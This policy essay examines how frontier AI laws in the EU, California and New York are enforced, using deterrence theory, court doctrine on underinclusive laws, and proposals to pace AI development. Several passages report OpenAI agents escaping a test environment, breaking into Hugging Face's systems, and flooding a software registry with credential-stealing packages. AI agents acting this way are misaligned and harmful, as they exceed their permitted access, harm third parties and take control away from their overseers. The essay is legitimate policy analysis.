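A developer might never admit that a model crossed the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will be crossed. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, demand documents, test the model and eventually order it off the market. But the Commission first needs a reason to suspect that the model crossed the threshold. Outsiders can estimate training compute, but in Epoch AI's test their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates would probably expose a model at ten times the threshold but not one slightly above it. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model for internal use may have no duty to report it.

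California has no register of frontier developers. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. But SB 53 does not authorize the office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and an accompanying set of recommendations, both from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. A developer can also limit what the office learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The attorney general has stronger powers, including subpoenas and lawsuits. SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers or violations, but the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

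New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, so rivals and journalists can see who is missing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

A developer might also admit that it has a frontier model but not report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the Commission, but LawAI doubts that the wording of the EU Act clearly required this. The Act defines a serious incident partly by harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the attack did no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI did not report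 an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four kinds require harm to have already happened, and the other requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that does not report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may therefore be obeying the law. Better detection of evaders would not fix this, because the flaw is in the law's drafting.

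Even an honest developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and, by OpenAI's own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. LawAI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from not looking.

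### The first attempts at enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought this especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

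Johnston's remark also points to a weakness in SB 53. The law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to advise it to promise less. If two developers take the same precautions but one has promised more, that developer may be the only one breaking the law.

The attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. On November 16 he sued, asking a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The caption of the complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified,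 and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court has not yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the subpoena got more information from OpenAI than SB 53's reporting rules had, but not all of it.

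### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analyzed offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain from a crime against what they expect to lose. In the simplest version, a developer gains G from breaking a rule and keeps it whether or not anyone catches it. With probability p, the authorities detect the breach and impose a fine F. On average the developer pays pF, so the fine deters it if

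pF > G, or equivalently F > G / p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing a model early, and that it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed $10 million / 0.5 = $20 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would cost this developer $500,000 on average. Even if detection were certain, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million. Hobbes would have called a fine smaller than the gain the price of the breach. The attorney general could try to count each missing document or false statement as a separate violation, but reaching $20 million would take at least twenty violations.

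A court can also take away the gain, as Bonta is asking it to do. The developer then keeps G only if it escapes, and the condition becomes

pF > (1 − p)G

With the same numbers, the fine now has to exceed only $10 million. An older law that lets the state recover profits may therefore deter a developer more than a newer law written for AI.

The EU's fines can be much larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum of 3 percent is $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection were only 10 percent, the expected fine would still be $150 million, fifteen times the amount needed to deter the breach in the example. But a company of that size takes in about $137 million a day, so even the maximum fine might not be enough if breaking the rule let it release a profitable model weeks before its rivals. The Commission may also impose much less than the maximum.

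Becker's formula suggests that a government can make up for weak detection with heavy fines, which cost less than inspectors. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts are reluctant to ruin one over a missing document. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, which favors measures that make punishment more likely, such as protecting whistleblowers.

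### Why developers may comply anyway

If fines were the only reason to comply, many developers would presumably ignore SB 53. But being caught can cost much more than the fine. If L is everything else that a developer loses when its breach becomes public, the condition for deterrence is

p(F + L) > G

In the first example, L has to exceed $19 million, or about 4 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 can fine. Lost contracts alone might add up to that much, because business customers often require suppliers to promise that they obey the law, and may be able to leave if the promise is false. Liability could add far more. A California court may presume that someone was negligent if they broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm that the law was meant to prevent. A victim would still have to show that the breach caused the harm, which would be easier if the developer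 had ignored its safety plan than if it had filed a report late.

Developers may also comply to protect their reputations. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted a stronger law after the attack. OpenAI may have changed its mind or wanted to look responsible, and either would give it a reason to comply.

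All of these losses depend on someone finding out. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied a motive that doesn't depend on detection, the belief that the authorities are entitled to obedience. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offenses such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who held this belief broke the law less often, even after he accounted for their fear of punishment and their own moral views. Fear of punishment was less closely linked to their behavior. The belief depended heavily on whether people thought officials used fair procedures, such as listening to people and treating them without bias, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

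Tyler uses "legitimacy" to mean what people believe about a government's right to rule, so his results can't establish that any government has that right. They do suggest that the full-enforcement view has some of the causation backwards. A government needs power to be obeyed, but it needs less if people think it is entitled to make rules.

It is harder to say how far this applies to AI companies. Tyler's subjects reported their own offenses, and people who respect the law may be less willing to admit breaking it. They were also individuals, most of whom would gain little from speeding, whereas a company answers to shareholders and may gain millions by evading a limit. But companies act through employees, and Tyler and his colleague Steven Blader later found that employees more readily follow workplace rules they consider legitimate. The engineers who calculate a model's training compute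 might refuse to falsify it for a law they respect.

If Tyler is right, the way a government makes a law affects how many developers will obey it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 followed public hearings and an expert report, and Anthropic supported the bill while several industry groups opposed it. In Europe, independent experts and companies helped write the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promises "increased trust" to those who sign it. LawAI proposes similar treatment for developers that report all their incidents, much as aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes. This could encourage honesty, but a developer might also report minor incidents to earn the regulator's trust while hiding a serious one.

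### Newsom's veto and the false sense of security

California nearly adopted a tougher law. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation would therefore have been more than $10 million, over ten times the maximum under SB 53.

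Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, in a passage quoted by the R Street Institute.

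The governor's objection concerned models that the bill did not cover, so it would have been just as strong if every developer had obeyed. He did not deny that the state may regulate AI. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that he had asked leading experts to help develop workable guardrails, and quoted him as saying the state had a responsibility to protect Californians from potentially catastrophic risks.

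False security counts against a law only if people drop better precautions because of it. Newsom offered no evidence that Californians would do this, and the October 2026 poll in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast does not suggest a complacent public. It is more plausible that legislators might think they had dealt with the problem and turn to something else. SB 53 guards against this to some extent by stating in its findings that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation. But SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, so if the threshold was misleading then, it probably still was in 2025.

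Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, defend thresholds by comparing them to speed limits. Choosing a limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments have to draw the line somewhere, and nobody concludes that they should give up speed limits. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute an excellent initial filter because it is measurable, hard to circumvent and closely related to a model's abilities. They would then test the models it selects to see which are dangerous.

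A speed limit does not have to catch every dangerous driver, because drivers who stay under it can still be guilty of reckless driving. Public nuisance law may play a role for AI similar to that of reckless driving law, because it could apply to dangerous models both small and large. If Bonta wins, Newsom's worry about small models will be less pressing. But a nuisance suit usually comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a compute threshold can trigger precautions in advance.

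The public may also trust a safety framework that nobody outside the company has checked, which may be a more serious kind of false assurance. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people by claiming to test its models under strict control when it did not. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, but its $1 million penalty limit makes the ban a weak deterrent.

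### Thresholds that go out of date

The speed-limit comparison also has a weakness. A car at 65 miles per hour is about as dangerous this year as it was last year, but developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited by the MIRI treaty's drafters, then what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take, after t years,

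10^26 / 3^t FLOP

That is about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after 2.1 years. The estimate is uncertain, and progress could be faster or slower.

More models exceed the threshold each year. An analysis reported by Mondaq projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A legislature will have to keep raising the threshold if it wants to cover only the most advanced models, or keep lowering it to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. SB 53's findings mention both tracking the frontier and preventing catastrophes, and no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

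The EU can change its threshold fastest. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable, so it can deal with a dangerous small model without changing the rule for everyone.

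California's process is slower. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them and whether outsiders can check. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust its scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power. In New York, the new office can make rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it will recommend updates each year. But the threshold is written into the statute, so changing it would probably take another act of the legislature.

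One reason to keep the decision with elected legislators is that an official who can lower a threshold at will can extend the law to people the legislature never meant to regulate. Arnold and Bernardo think a legislature can limit this danger by stating the law's purpose, setting a schedule for reviews and specifying what evidence the official must consider. They note that SB 1047's final draft had no way to update its definitions except an adjustment for inflation.

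Legislative delay also lets more capable models fall below the threshold. A bill that California passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a developer could by then match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, without breaking the law or telling anyone. As a partial remedy, LawAI suggests requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size. That would cover small models from companies that have already trained a large one, but not those from a new company that has trained only small models.

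## How courts judge a restriction that leaves part of the danger untouched

A cap that used the same thresholds as the EU, California and New York laws would leave out small models, some of which may be dangerous. A developer might ask a court to strike down the cap because of this gap. Judges have heard the same complaint about many other laws, and their answer depends mostly on which right the law restricts. American judges let a legislature regulate ordinary business a piece at a time, but they are suspicious of gaps in laws that restrict speech. A ruling decides only whether a limit is legal, but the judges' reasons are often relevant to whether it is justified.

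### Ordinary business regulation

In 1953 Oklahoma made it illegal for opticians to fit lenses, or even to put a customer's old lenses into new frames, without a prescription from an optometrist or an eye doctor. The law exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses. Opticians challenged the law and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955). Justice William Douglas conceded that the law might be "needless, wasteful" in many cases, but thought it enough that legislators could have considered it a rational way to deal with a real problem. He accepted the exemption because "reform may take one step at a time", and nothing in the record ruled out the possibility that ready-made glasses were a small business in Oklahoma or raised different problems.

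Lawyers call this rational-basis review, and governments rarely lose under it. In later cases the Court made the challenger rule out every reason the legislature might have had, and did not require the government to produce any evidence. If a training cap is ordinary business regulation, it will almost certainly survive, however many models it leaves out. But a foolish law can also pass this test. Douglas, quoting an earlier chief justice, said that people must turn to the polls, not the courts, for protection against a legislature's abuses.

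### Laws that restrict speech

Judges apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive law would serve that interest equally well.

California failed this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state had banned the sale of violent video games to children, saying that the games made them aggressive. But it left violent books, cartoons and films alone, although its own expert had found similar effects from cartoons. It also let children have the games if a parent or an aunt approved. The Supreme Court thought these gaps cast doubt on whether California was pursuing the aim it claimed or disliked video games.

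A restriction can survive even strict scrutiny when it leaves part of the danger untouched. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), a judicial candidate had signed a letter asking for campaign donations, which Florida forbids such candidates to do. She pointed out that Florida let a candidate's campaign committee ask the same people for money, and let the candidate thank them afterwards. The Court upheld the ban 5–4. The majority thought Florida could reasonably regard a candidate's personal request as the worst threat to public confidence in the courts and deal with it first.

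Laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* to uphold a law that forced the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, to sell it or close it in the United States. TikTok argued that the law ignored other apps that could collect just as much personal data. The Court replied that the First Amendment has no "freestanding underinclusiveness limitation", and that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. Under the Court's older cases, a law must promote a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A court applying this test therefore compares the law with having no law, rather than with perfect compliance.

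### Gaps in coverage and failures of enforcement

The Oklahoma opticians, the game sellers, the judicial candidate and TikTok each complained that the law left someone else free to do something similar. None argued that a law was invalid because people would secretly break it.

Legislators choose whom a law covers, so an odd exemption can reveal their motives in a way that successful evasion does not.

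Evasion can still matter if so many people break a law that it does no good, because the government will then struggle to show that the law serves its purpose. It can also matter if officials deliberately don't enforce the law, since their inaction is a choice, much like an exemption. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it, until a new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026. A user who had challenged the law during that period could fairly have questioned how urgent the danger was.

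*Brown* also makes it harder for a government to insist on complete enforcement. Under a voluntary system, stores were already turning away most children who tried to buy adult-rated games, although about one in five still succeeded. The Court held that a state does not have a compelling interest in every additional percentage point of success. A government may therefore have trouble justifying harsh measures if it needs them only to catch the last few evaders, even if the basic rule is valid.

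### Is a training run speech?

No American court has ruled on a training cap, and much would depend on whether judges consider training a model, or sharing its parameters (which lawyers usually call "weights"), a form of speech. The most important recent ruling on computer code involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing untraceable plastic pistols. New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed people in the state, and the company argued that all code is speech.

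Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected this argument for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Krause reasoned that code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment, so judges have to look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates, if anything. The opinion uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob a bank. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint described its files in too little detail for the court to judge them. The company then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its reply on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners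 v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), and by early December the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

Under Krause's approach, a training run looks more like operating a machine than like speaking, because the engineer who starts it is giving instructions to computers. In a 2001 case that Krause discusses, another appeals court held that such instructions are never protected speech, although code that one programmer shows another can be. An engineer could have a good claim to protection for publishing a training program as an article but still have no right to run it on 100,000 chips.

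The First Amendment claim for model weights is probably weaker than the claim for source code, which programmers read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, adds that no human writes weights or can read them. It compares safety rules for models to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, extends the argument to text that models produce, which he thinks is not any human's speech. He still gives models some protection as tools that help people speak and listen.

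Others think AI deserves much more protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a developer makes editorial choices, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction because holding him responsible for every book in his shop would have made him stock fewer, which would have harmed readers. Barthold thinks the same reasoning protects the public's access to what AI models write. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, wants courts to apply their most demanding test to rules aimed at language models. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, makes the narrower claim that a government raises First Amendment problems when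 it regulates the documents in which developers set out a model's values.

These arguments work best against a government that tries to control what models say, which a cap on compute does not do. A developer below the cap may use any data it likes and give its model any opinions. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* mentions a helpful comparison to a city rule limiting how loud outdoor concerts may be, which is constitutional if it applies to every kind of music but not if it singles out one genre. The same article gives the best reply, that people increasingly use large models to write, draw and compose, so a cap would restrict expression far more than incidentally. This reply might persuade a judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, but probably not strict scrutiny unless the government defends the cap by pointing to what the models would say, such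 as propaganda it dislikes.

Judges may also object to a permit rule because they distrust any system in which people need an official's approval before they may speak. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a licensing system for models to survive if it has proper procedures. The Supreme Court's film censorship cases suggest that those would be a short deadline for the official's decision and a quick route to a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build such protections into any licensing system. That seems wise, since they add little burden and would address some of the complaints about the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

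Restrictions on research are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think that a law letting officials classify AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional, and that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Scher, who also helped write the MIRI treaty, therefore recognizes that its research ban might be difficult to enforce in the United States.

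In the closest pending case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March a judge refused to block the law, finding a "distinct possibility" but not a likelihood that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The company has appealed. The case is about whether a state may make developers speak. A cap on training would not do that, but the case could affect the reporting duties that inspectors would need to enforce a cap.

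### Montana's right to compute

Montana has given computing its own legal protection, so a developer there may not have to prove that training is speech. The state's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act lists some qualifying interests, such as preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centers. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing a catastrophe also qualifies.

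The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version of Montana's Act, and members of the Ohio and New Hampshire legislatures introduced their own in 2025. The New Hampshire proposal was a constitutional amendment, which would be a stronger protection than Montana's ordinary statute because one legislature generally can't prevent a later one from passing a conflicting law. Montana's Act therefore mainly restrains state agencies and local governments. It doesn't restrain Congress, because federal law overrides state law.

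Suppose a Montana agency capped AI training and some developers evaded the cap. To show that the cap was narrowly tailored, the agency would have to compare it with less restrictive rules, taking into account how well officials could enforce each one. Say, for illustration, that developers would otherwise carry out 100 dangerous training runs and that the cap would prevent 60. If a rule requiring safety tests would also prevent 60, the cap fails, because the agency could protect people equally well with a less restrictive rule. If the tests would prevent only 30, the cap may survive even though 40 dangerous runs would still go ahead.

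The agency could try to prevent more of the remaining 40 by inspecting every large group of chips and monitoring how people use them. But that monitoring would burden lawful computing and need its own justification. A government that tried to satisfy the full-enforcement view might therefore make its cap illegal under the Montana test. Stopping even one more of the few runs that could cause a catastrophe might matter a great deal, and the agency could reasonably ask a judge to treat those runs differently from video games.

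### Proportionality and consistency in the EU

European judges also ask whether a restriction is proportionate. A government that restricts one of the EU's basic economic freedoms, such as the freedom to set up a business in another member state, must show that the restriction is suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Judges sometimes also ask whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

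In *Hartlauer* (2009), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a measure is suitable only if it genuinely pursues its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". To protect patients and public health spending, Austria required new private dental clinics to get a permit, which officials granted only if an area needed another clinic. They refused permits to Hartlauer, a German company. But group practices needed no permit, even though they might offer the same treatment with as many dentists. The Court ruled against Austria because of this inconsistency. It also objected that the system left officials too much discretion, which could be a problem for training-run permits too.

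*Hartlauer* too is about coverage, although its language sounds close to the full-enforcement view. The Court dealt with enforcement more directly a year later in *Stoß*. German states had given public operators a monopoly on sports betting, saying they wanted to reduce gambling addiction. The Court held that German judges could find the monopoly inconsistent with that aim if public operators were advertising heavily to attract gamblers while the authorities let private companies expand other, more addictive games. Foreign bookmakers were also illegally taking bets from Germans over the internet, but the Court held that the difficulty of stopping them did not in itself invalidate the monopoly.

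The EU's Court of Justice gives the EU legislature more freedom than it gives member states. On complex questions of policy, it usually overturns an EU law as disproportionate only if the law is manifestly inappropriate. An EU-wide cap would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a German or French one, which might also conflict with the AI Act.

### A worked example: a cap at 10^26 FLOP

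Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP in the United States to prevent catastrophes, but anyone in the country can still download foreign open-weight models as capable as those the cap forbids. The cap doesn't bind the foreign developers, so they aren't evading it, and no one can recall their models.

Under rational-basis review, the cap survives. Legislators could rationally think that fewer large training runs mean less danger, and could begin with the developers they can reach. The government would not have to produce evidence that they were right.

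Intermediate scrutiny is more demanding. The Supreme Court defers to Congress's predictions, but it has required the government to show that a danger is real and that the law will reduce it directly and materially. The foreign models then become a serious problem for the government, though how serious depends on the danger. If Congress fears that criminals will use a model to design a weapon, the government needs evidence that models above the cap would help them more than the ones they can already download. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups of people different models and comparing what they manage to do. A developer would look for contrary evidence, such as Anthropic's finding that rival models could reproduce the results that had alarmed the government. If the trials showed no difference, the government would have to base its case on future models. Without a cap, American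 developers would presumably move further ahead, and foreign open-weight models would follow some months later. The government could argue that the cap delays the next level of danger by those months, and perhaps by more if foreign developers learn from American models.

The foreign models matter much less if Congress fears that a developer will lose control of a model during training. Each run then adds its own risk, regardless of which models people can download, just as a second unsafe chemical plant adds to the danger from the first. The government would need evidence that the risk rises with the size of a run and that 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable limit. It would also have to explain why it had not chosen a milder rule that has worked elsewhere, such as mandatory safety tests.

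Under strict scrutiny, judges would defer to the government much less, and it would have to prove all this and show that no milder rule would work as well. It would also have to explain the gap. It can leave foreign developers alone because it can't regulate what they do abroad, but it has no obvious reason to let American companies host the foreign models and sell access to them. A judge might compare this to California's failure to restrict violent cartoons. The government could reply that banning the models would restrict speech even more. Barthold recounts that in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. On present evidence, I think a cap aimed at accidents might survive strict scrutiny, but one aimed at misuse probably would not.

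Suppose an EU member state adopted the same cap and the AI Act left it free to do so. Under *Stoß*, the state's inability to stop foreign developers would not by itself invalidate the cap. But if its ministries were paying schools and hospitals to adopt foreign models above the cap's level, the state would have trouble showing that it pursued its aim consistently. It would need an analysis of the risk, evidence that the cap would reduce it, and a reason for treating training more strictly than use. It could appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a government may act before scientists are certain, but European judges do not accept a purely hypothetical risk.

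### When may a violator complain that others escaped?

A developer that breaks a valid cap might argue that the government should not punish it while leaving other violators unpunished. In American law this defense, called selective prosecution, rarely succeeds. In the classic case where it did, *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, gave them to almost every white applicant and refused about 200 Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court freed a Chinese owner jailed for operating without a permit.

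A defendant who claims selective prosecution must show both that officials spared other people in a similar position and that they chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or criticism of the government. A developer can't meet this test by pointing to rivals who evaded the cap undetected, because officials can't decide to overlook a violation they don't know about.

*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is especially relevant to laws that rely on self-reporting. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, but the government prosecuted only a handful, all of whom had reported themselves or been named by others. David Wayte, who had written to officials that he would not register, argued that the government was punishing him for protesting. The Court disagreed because the government had pursued the people it could easily identify,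 and Wayte had not shown that it chose them for their protests. A government could probably enforce a training cap in the same way, but if it mainly punished developers that admitted their violations, others would learn not to report theirs.

A company also cannot avoid enforcement just because its competitors have escaped it. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the Court to suspend an order against its illegal pricing until the commission had acted against rivals that did the same. The Court refused. It left the commission to decide whether to pursue the whole industry at once or one company at a time, unless it clearly abused that discretion. European law likewise does not let anyone escape a rule by showing that officials unlawfully excused someone else.

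These rules are broadly consistent with van den Haag's view that another person's escape does not excuse the offender, and with Nathanson's view that the reason for the escape can matter. But they protect an offender less than Nathanson might want, because a bad motive is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who suspected that prosecutors were targeting Black people asked to see the government's files. The Court held that they first needed some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar offenders of other races. A developer that officials chose because of a political quarrel would face the same difficulty, since it would have to name a comparable violator that officials knew about and spared. This would be even harder if officials had found its training run through secret intelligence, because only they might know that any such violator existed.

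## Proposals to slow AI development and tolerate some error

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work for the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow their industry down. Over the next few months, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, developed a plan for how a government or the companies themselves might do this. The plan's designers accept that auditors will miss some forbidden research, and they estimate how much.

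### The open letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One version lists 1,171 names, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They added that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

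The signatories asked only that the government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, without necessarily stopping development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for one now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the vagueness is harmful because, as long as nobody knows what pacing would involve, opponents attack plans that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that no real plan would deliver.

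This is Rawls's problem of assurance, with AI companies in place of citizens. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If the companies mean what they say about pacing, a limit might need only modest penalties, provided that each company could check whether the others were complying. But an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer, and a company that supports pacing in principle may still oppose a particular limit.

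### Four options for the United States

A week after the letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four rules the US government could impose on American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to use all their compute to run models for customers.

Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company gains little from an advance that its rivals can read about, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety.

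The government could instead restrict which models companies use to automate their own research, perhaps allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. That sounds strict, but a company just under the limit for a year would run a total risk of

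1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. Lifland and colleagues think a risk limit would be the best of the four if a government ran it well. They also consider it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because estimates of risk are subjective.

They would like domestic pacing to grow into an international agreement similar to the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the project published earlier in the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. In it, the United States and China agree to pause progress in AI software just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but keep building up huge amounts of compute.

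Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares that compute to flammable structures built in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The extra compute could help researchers make AI safer, but it would also let AI improve itself much faster if the deal broke down. A breach that would do little harm in the first year of the agreement could therefore be disastrous in the tenth. Governments that tolerate some evasion at first might have to tolerate less and less over time.

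### How a company would account for its compute

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs a way to check what companies use their compute for. Even a company that has promised only to delay a training run could break that promise by doing the run on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using others.

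Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and a company could use them all at once when the delay ended. In the meantime, a rival might steal them. Lifland would therefore limit the compute that companies use for research as well as for the final training runs.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures would work:

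1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the entry shows how many chip-hours it used, who owns it, what code and data it involved, and which other jobs it started.
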